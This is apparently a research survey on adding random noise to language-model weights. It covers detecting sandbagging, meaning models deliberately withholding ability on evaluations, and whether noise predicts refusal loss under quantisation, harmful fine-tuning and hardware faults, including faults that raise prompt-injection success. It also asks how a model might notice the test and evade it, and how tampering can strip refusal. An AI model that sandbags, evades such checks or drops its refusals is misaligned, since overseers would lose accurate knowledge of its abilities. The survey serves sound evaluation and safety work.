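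### A replication without multiple choice

*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 350 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The model had to write a number for each answer, with no options to choose from, so guessing can't explain the gains. The experiment used ten seeds and five noise levels, and ran every noised copy with both a normal prompt and one that told it to be much less capable than normal.

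The model's real ability came back with only some of the random seeds, but that is still stronger evidence of recovery than some of the much larger ratios on multiple-choice tests. A test with few seeds could easily miss the recovery. If 30 per cent of seeds worked, five seeds would all fail about 17 per cent of the time. If only 10 per cent worked, all five would fail 59 per cent of the time. Unless a test includes dozens of seeds, the lack of a rise in score is therefore weak evidence that a model is not withholding ability.

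The replication also shows that the noise restored the model's written reasoning. The model most often underperformed by skipping this reasoning and giving only an answer. Across the noised copies, accuracy under the sandbagging prompt was closely related to how often the model skipped its reasoning. Under the normal prompt, the model rarely skipped it at any noise level tested.

So noise seems to have worked mostly by making the model write out its reasoning again. The recovery is real, but this kind of sandbagging is rather shallow, and anyone who read the answers would have noticed the missing steps. Some answers contained subtler errors, including one that treated an event that happened every hundred years as if it happened every year. It is harder to tell from the accuracy figures whether noise also corrects errors like this, because skipped reasoning accounts for so much of the change.

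Whether the model underperformed at all depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, which is similar to the Mistral Large result. Testers should try several wordings before reporting that noise recovered ability from a prompted model.

### Honest models that also improve

The test assumes that noise rarely helps a model that is trying. Gan and Isola found that for large models it often does. They define the density of better models near the original as:

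δ(t) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + t]

Here s is the score on a task and t is the improvement required. When t = 0, δ is the share of noised copies that match or beat the original. They measured this share with 500 noised copies of Qwen2.5 models at σ = 0.001. On GSM8K, it rose from 0 per cent for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 64 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8 to 60 per cent.

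These shares overstate how often noise helps. The models answered at temperature 1, so their scores would vary from run to run even without noise. If the noise did nothing, about half of the copies would still match or beat the original. A share of 64 per cent therefore suggests that light noise does a large model little harm, and is weaker evidence that most nearby models are better. More tellingly, the share of copies that improved by a clear margin, such as 5 percentage points, also rose with model size.

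The selection and voting method of Gan and Isola, called RandOpt, draws 5,000 noised copies at σ = 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, scores each on 200 training questions, and lets the best 50 vote on separate test questions. Because the test questions played no part in the choice, luck in choosing can't account for the gains:

| Model | Task | Unmodified | Unmodified, with repeated answers voting | Best 50 noised copies voting |
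|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Countdown | 0.1% | 0.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Countdown | 10.0% | 12.8% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Countdown | 10.8% | 25.6% | 63.6% |
| OLMo3-7B (base) | Countdown | 9.8% | 11.5% | 30.2% |
| OLMo3-7B (base) | MATH-500 | 31.3% | 36.2% | 59.3% |
| OLMo3-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 82.9% | 81.4% | 89.5% |

Voting produces part of these gains, and a single copy does less well, so they are not values of φ. But when Gan and Isola used only the best copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on four mathematics tests, it still beat the original substantially. Low starting scores again inflate the relative gains. Dividing the last column by the unmodified score gives 84 for the smallest Qwen model, even though it got fewer than one puzzle in ten right after the improvement.

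A bug in the code for these experiments restarted the random-number generator for every matrix, so matrices of the same shape received identical noise. Gan and Isola checked the effect with 600 copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown. The faulty noise gave 54.0 per cent and independent noise gave 55.6 per cent, so the bug doesn't explain the gains.

### Whether those improvements would raise false alarms

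The sandbagging test searches the same region of weight space, with 105 noised models between σ = 0.001 and 0.003. If only 1 per cent of random changes in that region improved an honest model by a given margin, the test would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. The risk of a false positive is also greatest for large models, whose hidden abilities would matter most.

Yet the honest controls that Tice and colleagues reported improved very little, with ratios such as 1.028 and 1.074. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. On a multiple-choice test, an honest model that knows the answer has few ways to lose the mark. In Gan and Isola's GSM8K test, the model had to put its final number after a particular marker, and a strict checker rejected correct answers that appeared elsewhere. This is why format repairs made up so much of the gain.

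A tester can reduce these false alarms by checking the format before adding noise. If a more lenient scorer or a worked example in the prompt raises the score as much as noise does, the tester doesn't need to assume that the model was holding back on purpose.

The open training recipe of OLMo3-7B is the best evidence that the gains Gan and Isola report don't come from breaking up sandbagging. Their other arguments are weaker. They consider sandbagging unlikely in a model with half a billion parameters. That is plausible for a model that hasn't been prompted to sandbag, but a prompt can make a model with 1.5 billion parameters do so. They cite a GSM8K score of 61.2 per cent as an example of the smaller model's gain, but their results table gives that score for a variant that searches in steps, and 54.1 per cent for random sampling. They also argue that if a model only sometimes gave wrong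 answers to questions it could solve, a vote over repeated answers would recover the ability, and RandOpt usually beat such votes. But a vote wouldn't recover the ability if the model withheld the same answers every time.

A toy experiment in the same paper suggests why noise can't easily separate sandbagging from other causes. Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue curves, then tested 1,000 noised copies of each on a straight line. A network trained on several kinds of curve often continued the line wrongly, but its noised copies continued it in many ways, some of them correct. A network trained only on straight lines already continued it correctly, and noise didn't improve it. None of the untrained network's noised copies continued it well.

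Noise helped when the network had learned the right behaviour but produced a different one. The model might have been sandbagging, putting its answer in the wrong place, or guessing when it should have reasoned. A rise in score shows that a small change to the weights can produce better behaviour, but not why the model didn't already behave that way.

Noised copies that improve at one task tend to get worse at others. But if a single mechanism holds a model back on many tasks, a copy that breaks the mechanism should improve on all of them. This difference might help testers tell withheld ability from an ordinary gain caused by noise. They could pick the copy that scores best on one suspect task and test it on the others. The idea is untested, and it would fail for a model that sandbags on only one task.

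### How easy the better copies are to find

Even when a large share of a model's noisy copies perform better than the original, a tester may not be able to pick one out. Lžičař examined this in *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sets of Countdown puzzles. Lžičař compared copies chosen from ordinary random noise with copies chosen from a much smaller set of directions, used the same number of questions for both searches, and fixed every choice before looking at the test scores.

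The smaller set of directions did better on two of the four puzzle sets and worse on the other two, and the outcome depended on the rule for choosing a copy. Choosing copies by their test scores gave stronger results, but this isn't possible in real use, where the right answers aren't known in advance. A further check with independent noise also gave reason for caution.

Lžičař's audit doesn't refute the claim that better copies are common, because it covers one model and one task and is mainly about finding such copies. But it does rule out the method behind φ, which selects the best noised copy by its score on the same questions used to report the result. This method will tend to make noise look more useful than it is. In the sandbagging test, some apparent false alarms and some apparent detections would therefore disappear on fresh questions.

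### Models trained to withhold ability

Prompted sandbagging may be unusually easy to disrupt because the model has to read an instruction and keep following it throughout its answer. Fine-tuning can instead build the underperformance into the weights, where it may be as stable as anything else the model has learned. Tice and colleagues reported gains for both prompted and fine-tuned models, but a later test on a 70-billion-parameter model was much less encouraging.

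In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers added noise through low-rank adapters to models trained to underperform on certain tasks unless given a password. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models withheld ability and 1.038 on tasks where they did not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but small and inconsistent. The researchers typically saw ratios of about 2 in models prompted to underperform.

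The difference is of little practical use because the results vary too much. The paper gives the spread as ±0.116 for withheld tasks and ±0.076 for the others. If these are standard deviations and the ratios follow a bell curve, a threshold of 1.1 would flag 48 per cent of withheld tasks and 21 per cent of the others. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more withheld tasks, and lowering it would do the opposite.

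Noise also raised scores somewhat when the researchers supplied the password, even though the models should not have been withholding ability then. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* concludes that the method can't distinguish sandbagging from ordinary under-elicitation, in which nobody has yet found the prompt or training that brings out a model's full ability. Gan and Isola's gains would lead one to expect this ambiguity.

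The noise was low-rank, and adding noise directly to every weight might have worked better or worse. Either way, the large amount of computation would be hard to avoid. With 500 noised copies and 1,000 questions, a tester has to generate half a million answers, which is practical for short questions but not for tasks in which a model works with tools for many steps.

In the same study, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a task brought out withheld ability more effectively than noise did. Honest models improved too, so fine-tuning was better at recovering ability than at proving that a model had hidden it. It is probably the better starting point for someone who mainly needs to know what a model can do. Noise is more useful when no correct demonstration exists, provided the tester can still recognise a better answer.

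### Whether a model could notice the noise

A model that could detect noise being added to its weights might behave differently during the test. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* shows that models can detect a related kind of noise, in their activations rather than their weights. Researchers disturbed the activations for one of two sentences in eight open-weight models of 8 to 36 billion parameters. When the noise was strong enough, every model identified the disturbed sentence with at least about 80 per cent accuracy, and most reached 100 per cent.

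The models could often detect noise without a second sentence for comparison. They were asked whether a sentence had been disturbed. When it hadn't, each model answered yes at most 12.6 per cent of the time. At the strongest noise that still let them answer simple questions, most answered yes at least 95.9 per cent of the time. One model, Olmo3.1-32B, could locate a disturbed sentence better than chance after pre-training alone, so the ability doesn't depend on chat training.

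The result may not carry over to weight noise, which the study did not test. The study's noise affected only the target sentence, so the model processed the rest of the prompt, including the question, normally. Weight noise affects how a model processes every word, which leaves no undisturbed text to compare with. Weight noise may also damage whatever the model would use to detect it.

A tester could check whether a model detects weight noise by asking the original and many noised copies if their weights have been changed. If the noised copies didn't say yes more often than the original, that would be modestly reassuring. If they did, the noise might simply have made them more likely to say yes to anything, which the tester could check with a few unrelated yes-or-no questions. Even a model that detected the noise would have to keep sandbagging despite it to defeat the test, and nobody has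 yet shown a model doing either.

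## Whether random noise predicts real changes to the weights

People quantise and fine-tune released models, and hardware errors occasionally corrupt a weight. Random noise tests are at best a weak guide to the effects of any of these changes. In one model, 4-bit quantisation weakened refusal more than random noise that did similar general damage, while in another it didn't weaken refusal at all. Harmful fine-tuning can remove refusal with a weight change thousands of times smaller in norm than the random noise a model tolerates.

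### Quantisation compared with noise

Quantisation ought to be the easiest case for noise to predict, since both change nearly every weight by a small amount. *Aligned but Fragile* applied both to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One of its two quantised versions keeps the weights in 4 bits and the activations in 16, and the other uses 4 bits for both. The last three columns give the attack success rate according to each scorer:

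| Change to the model | Perplexity | Task accuracy | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1 (unit not stated) | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
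| Activation noise, 10% of the activations' spread | 15.9 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |

At a perplexity of 13.9, the quantised model did worse than the noised one on all three measures, by 10 points on the HarmBench classifier and about 20 on the others. But this quantised version also rounds the activations, whereas the noise was added only to the weights. Adding noise to the activations instead, at a slightly higher perplexity, gave almost the same rates as quantisation on two of the three measures. Much of the gap may therefore come from rounding the activations rather than from how the weights changed.

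The version with only its weights in 4 bits is a fairer comparison. It raised perplexity less than the mildest noise did and lowered task accuracy by about the same amount, yet it raised the rate of harmful answers from 10.7 to 21.0 per cent, while the noise raised it only to 14.7 per cent. This evidence is suggestive, because it seems to come from a single draw and the difference of 6.3 points would have a standard error of about 3.1 if the two sets of answers were independent. Matching on perplexity would probably widen the difference, because the noise would have to be weaker. The loss in this model rose with the square of σ, so noise that raised perplexity only to 9.0 would have had a σ of about 0.6.

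Qwen2-7B-Instruct behaved differently. With its weights in 4 bits, its harmful answers went from 29.7 to 27.7 per cent by the HarmBench classifier, and its keyword rate stayed at 33.3 per cent. The mildest noise left it at 31.4 and 33.1 per cent. Anyone who had used the Llama-3 results to estimate how much worse quantisation is than noise would have been wrong about Qwen2. (Rounding the activations as well wrecked Qwen2, so that version allows no comparison.)

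The result also depends on whether the tester matches quantisation and noise on task accuracy or on perplexity. In the version of Llama-3 with 100 extra steps of safety training, task accuracy was 54.5 per cent with 4-bit weights and activations, close to the 55.7 per cent under the strongest weight noise. Keyword rates were also similar, at 31.7 and 32.3 per cent. The HarmBench rate was slightly higher after quantisation (14.7 against 11.3 per cent), and the Llama Guard 3 rate was much higher after noise (38.0 against 25.0 per cent). But perplexity was 15.1 in the quantised model and 63.6 in the noised one. Quantisation looks much worse for refusal than noise when the two are matched on perplexity, but not when they are matched on accuracy, so a tester comparing them should report both comparisons.

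Llama-3 lost more of its refusal than Qwen2 under both noise and weight-only quantisation, which is some evidence that noise predicts the effect of quantisation. With only two models, though, there was an even chance that the order would match by luck. The paper also specifies only the number of bits used in quantisation. Since 4-bit formats differ in how they group and round the weights, another format could give different results.

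### Why rounding error is not independent noise

The simplest kind of quantisation rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step s:

e = s · round(w/s) − w

Here e is the rounding error. Suppose a group of weights shares one step size, s, the largest weight in the group is 0.06, and the format has 15 evenly spaced values from −7s to 7s. Then s is about 0.0086. If the errors are spread evenly across the step, their typical size is s/√12, or about 0.0025, which is within the range of noise scales that testers use. A tester might reasonably add noise with σ = 0.0025 and expect a result similar to rounding's.

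The rounding errors and the random noise have the same typical size, but they differ in most other ways. The weights determine the rounding errors, so quantising the model again gives the same errors, and averaging over repeats adds nothing. Quantising sets every weight smaller in magnitude than half a step to exactly zero, which would be about 17 per cent of the weights in a group with a standard deviation of 0.02. Noise would instead move those weights up or down from their old values. One unusually large weight also enlarges the step, and so the error, for every other weight in its group.

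These patterns matter because of how errors combine. For any particular change e, with slopes g and second derivatives H as before, the rise in loss is approximately:

g·e + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ eᵢ eⱼ

Averaging over independent noise removes every term except the trace of the Hessian, but rounding leaves the off-diagonal terms in place. A model has billions of billions of pairs of weights, each with its own off-diagonal term. If these terms tend even slightly to share a sign, their sum could outweigh the diagonal terms, making quantisation either less or more damaging than noise of the same size.

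Some quantisation methods choose the roundings together, so that the errors roughly cancel on a sample of ordinary text. That keeps perplexity low, but the errors need not cancel on harmful requests if the sample contains none. This might explain how a quantised model can still predict Wikipedia well but refuse fewer harmful requests. For Llama-3 this is a guess, because the rounding method is unknown.

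A tester can check whether the arrangement of the errors matters in a given model by randomising their signs. The tester subtracts the original weights from the quantised ones to get the errors, gives each error a random sign, and adds the results to the original weights at full precision. Each weight then moves exactly as far as it did under quantisation, but the errors no longer line up with one another or with the weights. Twenty such copies would show the range of results that errors of this size produce by chance. If the real quantised model refuses less often than every one of the twenty copies, the arrangement is causing the harm, and random noise would not have predicted it at any σ.

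### Does VISAGE predict damage from fine-tuning?

Peng and colleagues make the most direct claim that noise predicts a real change. They argue that VISAGE, their average safety score over a range of random noise, measures before any fine-tuning how badly it will damage a model. They call the score task-agnostic because it doesn't depend on the fine-tuning data.

Their test used two models. They trained all the weights of LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, going through the examples five times, and then gave each model all 520 AdvBench requests. These are the attack success rates:

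| Harmful examples | LLaMA2-7B-chat (VISAGE 85.3) | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 (VISAGE 73.3) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.2% | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% | 1.3 points |

LLaMA2 has the higher VISAGE score and the lower attack success rate in every row, as the claim requires. This is very little evidence, because a score unrelated to fine-tuning damage would still put two models in the right order half the time. The rows aren't separate confirmations, because they all compare the same two models.

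The differences are also small. After training on ten examples, the 4-point difference between Vicuna and LLaMA2 has a standard error of about 2.1 points from the choice of requests alone, and the choice of training examples adds more uncertainty. Vicuna was 2.3 points worse before training, so the ten examples raised its rate by only 1.7 points more than LLaMA2's. The ordinary attack success rates of the unmodified models would have predicted the same order with far less computation.

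Peng and colleagues could have run a better test. They had calculated VISAGE for four models, and it ranks one pair differently from the ordinary rate. LLaMA3-8B-instruct scored higher than LLaMA2 on VISAGE, but it answered two of the 520 requests, while LLaMA2 answered one. Fine-tuning LLaMA3 as well would have shown which measure predicted the result better, although a difference of one request is weak grounds for a prediction from the ordinary rate. A convincing study would need more models. With four models, a predicted ranking would match the actual one perfectly by chance once in 24 times, and with five, once in 120.

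Which of the two models is safer hardly matters here to someone deciding whether to release one, because training on ten examples took the safer model from refusing almost everything to answering 85 per cent of requests. Once both rates are near 90 per cent, there is little room for a difference. It might be more useful to compare the models earlier in training, for example by counting how many examples each needs before it answers half the requests.

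The data mattered much more than the model. Peng and colleagues also trained both models for ten passes over 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones, and the attack success rates were 0.2 per cent for LLaMA2 and 1.3 per cent for Vicuna. LLaMA2 had the same VISAGE score before either training run, but its attack success rate was 95.4 per cent after training on one dataset and 0.2 per cent after training on the other. A score calculated without the data can't be used to predict that difference. At most it could be used to rank models that will all receive the same training.

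### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Peng and colleagues explain the two outcomes by saying that harmful training moves a model out of its safety basin, while the mixed training keeps it inside. They saved the weights after each pass through the data and plotted them on the line from the original model to the final one. A random line would have been almost perpendicular to that path, so it would have shown hardly any of the movement.

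That is a sensible way to draw the path, but it weakens the link to VISAGE, because the plot shows the basin along the fine-tuning direction, while VISAGE measures it along random directions. The plot was also bound to show the model leaving the basin somewhere, since Peng and colleagues chose a line that ends at a model they already knew had stopped refusing.

Chen and colleagues compared how performance changes as the weights move in different directions. It stays stable within a basin along random directions and drops immediately along the worst-case direction. Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes, and their position depended on the fine-tuning data. In the third version of the paper, fine-tuning on harmful examples destroyed the models' refusal behavior but preserved their other abilities. This corrects the first version's account of harmful fine-tuning, but the abstract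 still has the older wording, so the body of the third version is the better source to cite.

Harmful fine-tuning moved the weights by a total length of 0.071, whereas the basin along random directions extended to about 251, the length of noise with σ = 0.003 on seven billion weights. The fine-tuned model had moved less than 0.03% of that distance, yet it had already stopped refusing harmful requests. So if "inside the basin" is supposed to mean "safe", it can't be defined as being within a certain distance of the original weights.

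Both results follow from the geometry. Take a change of length r in a model with n weights, and suppose for now that the loss is level at the starting point. The average rise in loss over random directions, and the rise in the most sharply curved direction, are approximately:

random: ½ r² · tr(H)/n

steepest: ½ r² · λ_max

Here tr(H)/n is the average curvature over all n directions, and λ_max is the largest. If most directions are nearly flat and a few curve sharply, the average is much smaller than the largest. In a model with seven billion weights where only 1,000 directions had any curvature, all equally, a random change would have to be about 2,600 times as long as a deliberate one to do the same damage, since √(7,000,000,000/1,000) ≈ 2,600.

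If the loss isn't level, a deliberate change can also follow the gradient and raise the loss by r‖g‖, while a random change of the same length typically raises or lowers it by only about r‖g‖/√n. This matters for refusal because a model that has finished safety training may be at a low point of the safety loss but still on a steep slope for a different goal that an attacker chooses.

The distances from Chen and colleagues also show why adding more draws wouldn't help. Noise with σ = 0.003 is about 3,500 times as long as the fine-tuning change, but its component in the direction of fine-tuning is typically only 1/24 as long as that change. No realistic number of draws would produce a component as long as the fine-tuning change. For a component that long to be typical, a tester would have to raise σ to 0.071, more than three times the size of a typical weight (0.02), which would destroy the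 model being tested.

Tolerance of noise may still help predict what ordinary fine-tuning does. Chen and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning will preserve a model's earlier abilities if it stays within the basin, and there is no particular reason for a benign dataset to push the model towards the steepest directions. In one of their own comparisons, a model trained to withstand weight changes, using sharpness-aware minimisation, tolerated noise better than one trained with AdamW, a standard method. But when both were then fine-tuned on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the noise-tolerant model forgot more. Like Peng and colleagues' comparison, this one involved a single pair of models, and its result was the opposite of theirs.

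In 2024, before these experiments, Wei and colleagues found that about 3 per cent of a model's parameters were critical to refusal. Noise with the same σ for every weight would put only about 3 per cent of its squared length, or about 17 per cent of its length, into those parameters. The rest would go into weights that mostly do other things, so noise strong enough to disturb refusal may also disturb grammar and arithmetic. Someone deliberately tampering with a model can concentrate the whole change on the parameters critical to refusal, so surviving random noise sets no upper limit on the harm that tampering can do.

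### Hardware faults

Hardware faults are random, unlike fine-tuning, but the changes they make to weights vary too much in size for any bell curve to imitate. A computer stores a weight as a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a fraction that sets its exact value. If a weight of 0.02 is stored in the 16-bit format float16, flipping the last bit of its fraction changes it by about 0.000015, while flipping the first bit of its exponent changes it to about 1,311. *Not All Errors Are Equal*, which injected faults into three open-weight models on 13 tasks, found that particular exponent bits account for most of the severity of faults in this format.

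Counting faults is therefore a poor way to estimate their effect. In the OPT-125M experiment in *Rotated Robustness*, each trial flipped 3 in 10,000 bits, or roughly 200,000 bits in a model of that size. Most copies still worked, and in some of those that collapsed, one of the flipped bits could cause the collapse by itself.

Perplexity also misses faults that change what a model does without breaking its language. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over several steps. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight, more than error-correcting memory can repair. They used three models of 27 to 30 billion parameters and compared more than 4,300 faulty runs with about 2,400 clean ones.

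Most faults had little effect. On a set of smart-home tasks, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell from 75.6 to 71.4 per cent. Its average output became 51 per cent longer, mainly because some faulty copies repeated a single token until they reached their limit. Agents never recovered from this repetition, but Qwen3.6-27B still finished the task in about a quarter of the cases where a fault had made it call a tool incorrectly.

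For security, Rubey and colleagues used prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads while working contains an attacker's instructions. They counted only pairs of clean and faulty runs in which the agent did its own task correctly, which keeps broken models from looking secure. On average, faults made almost no difference:

| Model | Injections that worked, clean | Injections that worked, with faults |
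|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 51.3% | 49.7% |

Rubey and colleagues then took one fault that had led to a successful injection and ran the same corrupted copy of Qwen3.6-27B on the whole benchmark. Injections worked 43 per cent of the time, up from 31, and in tasks set in a workplace chat program the rate rose from 57 to 92 per cent. The agent's success at its proper tasks went from 56 to 58 per cent, so monitoring ordinary performance would not have revealed the fault. The result shows that one corrupted weight in 27 billion can make a model markedly less secure while leaving its ability intact. It does not show how common such faults are, because they picked this one for the harm it had already done.

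Their results for harmful actions are less clear. In scenarios that tempt an agent to act against its employer, faults raised the rate for Qwen3.6-27B from 33.3 to 42.2 per cent and slightly lowered it for the other two models. The 42.2 per cent would match 38 harmful runs out of 90. If there were 90 runs, the standard error of the faulty rate alone would be about 5 points, and the rise could easily be chance. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from normal variation between runs.

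A tester concerned about hardware faults should flip random bits in the number format the model will run in, and should look at the worst of the altered copies as well as the average. If one fault in 100 weakened refusal, the tester would need about 300 independent faults to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that did, and would have to test each copy on enough requests to detect the change.

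## Training models to withstand weight noise

If a model stops refusing harmful requests under slight weight noise, its developer can train it further. The best evidence is for more of the usual safety training. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 100 extra steps of it clearly reduced harmful answers under noise, while a refinement designed for noise added little benefit beyond what chance could explain. Adding noise during pre-training makes a small language model far more tolerant of it, but this was tested on text prediction rather than on refusing requests.

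### Computing gradients at noised weights

The most direct method is to train on the noise itself, as Murray and Edwards did with small networks in the 1990s. Chen and colleagues apply the idea to language models and call it the Gaussian-augmented optimiser. It minimises the average loss of noised copies:

L(θ) = −E[log p(x | θ + ε)], with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here p(x | θ + ε) is the probability that a noised copy gives to the training text x. Each training step works like this:

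1. Take a batch of text and draw new noise for each example.
2. Run the model with the noised weights and compute the gradient of the loss there.
3. Discard the noise and apply the gradient to the original weights.

Averaging over small noise adds about (σ²/2)·tr(H) to the loss, so training now reduces the curvature around the weights as well as the error.

Chen and colleagues pre-trained a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 model this way with σ = 0.01. They compared it with a model trained by ordinary AdamW and with two other ways of seeking flat regions. Continuous dropout multiplies activations by random numbers during training. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) estimates which small weight change would raise the loss most and computes the gradient there, which doubles the computation. The table gives each model's loss on web text. In the last two rows, fine-tuning has moved every model's weights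 the same distance, the longest tested:

| | AdamW | Gaussian noise | Continuous dropout (σ = 0.1) | SAM (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.06 | 3.08 |
| Weight noise, σ = 0.01 | 3.13 | 3.13 | 3.10 | 3.12 |
| Weight noise, σ = 0.02 | 3.68 | 3.19 | 3.25 | 3.32 |
| Weight noise, σ = 0.03 | 6.08 | 3.36 | 3.87 | 4.08 |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics | 7.64 | 4.57 | 11.79 | 5.88 |
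| Fine-tuned on code | 8.07 | 5.18 | 11.72 | 5.55 |

The model trained on noise tolerated three times its training noise with little damage. At σ = 0.01 it only matched AdamW because it started with a slightly higher loss, so a developer who expects only very light disturbances would gain nothing from this training. SAM forgot less than the noise-trained model over short fine-tuning distances but more over longer ones.

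In a longer pre-training run, the noise-trained model reached a loss of 2.97 and the AdamW model 2.94. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned both on Alpaca's instructions with a standard optimiser, which raised the losses to 3.37 and 3.49. The noise-trained model therefore forgot roughly a quarter less, and it learned the new task at nearly the same rate. Most of the multiple-choice scores hardly changed in either model, so the noise training mainly helped preserve the ability to predict text.

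The noise was added only during pre-training, and this GPT-2 model had no safety training to protect, so these results don't show how to repair a finished chat model. Chen and colleagues also leave open whether the basin is easier or harder to widen in larger models.

### Comparing the loss on either side

*Aligned but Fragile* starts from a finished chat model. It first gives the model 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then ten steps of "zeroth-order" refinement, a method that uses values of the loss but no gradients. For each random direction v, it measures the safety loss f at two points on opposite sides of the current weights:

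g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) · v

θ ← θ − ηg

Here β sets how far away the two points are and η sets the step size. If β is 0.001 and the losses are 0.52 and 0.50, the fraction is 10, and the weights move by 10η in the direction of −v. Each update averages eight such measurements. In the main version, v is zero outside the few layers with the highest sensitivity scores.

The paper's algorithm also multiplies g by the number of weights. That factor is correct for directions of length 1, but v is Gaussian and far longer, so the factor would make each step hundreds of millions of times too long. Anyone copying the method should leave it out.

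Averaged over v, the update follows the slope of the average loss under noise of scale β, so it penalises curvature as the Gaussian-augmented optimiser does. Suppose ordinary training has reached the bottom of a valley, where f has no slope. If the valley is symmetric, the loss is equal on both sides and the weights don't move, however steep the sides are. If one side is gentler, its loss is lower, so the weights move towards it. The paper proves that one sufficiently small step reduces the expected damage from noise, provided the slope of f is exactly zero beforehand, a condition that a model is unlikely to meet after 100 training steps.

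The estimate is also extremely rough. Four layers of Llama-3-8B hold about 870 million weights, so an average over eight random directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.0001 with the slope it estimates. The method could still work if most directions hardly affect the loss, as the paper assumes, but ten steps give it little time to do so.

### What the refinement gained

The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct show how much each stage contributed. The first figure in each cell is the rate of harmful answers by the HarmBench classifier, and the second is the share of answers without a refusal phrase:

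| Condition | Original | After 100 steps of safety training | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged weights | 10.7% / 13.3% | 6.7% / 7.3% | 7.0% / 7.7% |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 (unit not stated) | 16.7% / 28.3% | 12.0% / 14.7% | 10.7% / 15.6% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% / 22.8% | 9.0% / 13.7% | 9.0% / 10.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% / 41.3% | 14.7% / 31.7% | 12.3% / 27.3% |

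Ordinary safety training accounted for most of the improvement in every row. When responses were scored by refusal phrases, it also roughly halved the damage from noise, from a rise of 15.0 percentage points to 7.4. When they were scored by the HarmBench classifier, the rise shrank only from 6.0 points to 5.3, so most of the improvement on that measure came from the model being safer before noise was added.

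Under weight noise, the refinement lowered the HarmBench rate by 1.3 points, or four requests out of 300. Even if only those four results changed, and each was equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. The share of answers without a refusal phrase rose slightly, and an appendix gives the figure after refinement as 17.3 per cent instead of 15.6.

Other results also give reason to doubt that the refinement caused the fall. Applying it to all the layers didn't change the results at σ = 2. The three ways of selecting layers, which all gave the same HarmBench rate under this noise, also gave almost the same perplexity without noise: 9.4227, 9.4228 and 9.4229, up from 9.4069. Three different updates would be unlikely to have such similar effects. A shared processing step, such as saving the weights in bfloat16, could explain the match. That format appears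 in the settings only for the selected-layer runs. Saving the unrefined model in bfloat16 and testing it with the same noise would show whether the format caused the fall.

The gains under quantisation are larger. With both weights and activations in 4 bits, Llama Guard 3 flagged 25.0 per cent of answers before refinement and 17.7 per cent after. But small differences between models can have large effects once the models are quantised. With 4-bit weights, refining all the layers lowered the HarmBench rate from 9.0 to 6.7 per cent, while refining the layers chosen by either pruning score raised it. All these models had nearly identical perplexity before quantisation. It would take several repeats with different seeds to show that the refinement helps.

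Ten steps of refinement gave a lower average attack success rate than ten more steps of ordinary training in every condition plotted. Refinement added only 152 seconds to a training run of 1,147 seconds (about 13 per cent) and used a third of the peak memory.

Results for Qwen2-7B-Instruct support the same order of priorities. At σ = 2, ordinary safety training cut the model's HarmBench rate from 24.9 to 11.6 per cent. Refining all its layers brought the rate to 11.1 per cent and left the share of answers without a refusal phrase at about 28 per cent.

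### Protecting only the weights that matter for safety

Flattening the loss around every weight may restrict parts of the model that have nothing to do with refusal. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, apply SAM to a small group of weights instead. Their method, ShaPO, works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell safe answers from unsafe ones using the model's final-layer activations.
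2. Compare the probe's direction p with each value vector vⱼ, a group of weights that a layer can add to the hidden state, and select the 1 per cent with the highest |vⱼ · p|.
3. Compute the gradient g_S of the safety loss for the selected weights, and shift only those weights by ε_S = ρ · g_S/‖g_S‖, the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. Compute the gradient again at the shifted weights, and use it to update all of the original weights.

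The shift happens at every fifth training step. For a small ρ, the loss at the shifted weights is approximately:

f(θ) + ρ‖g_S‖ + (ρ²/2) · λ_max(H_S)

H_S is the Hessian for the selected weights alone. Training with Gaussian noise penalises average curvature over all directions. This method instead penalises the steepest slope and the sharpest curvature among the weights linked to safety, so it is aimed more at resisting deliberate changes to the weights than random ones.

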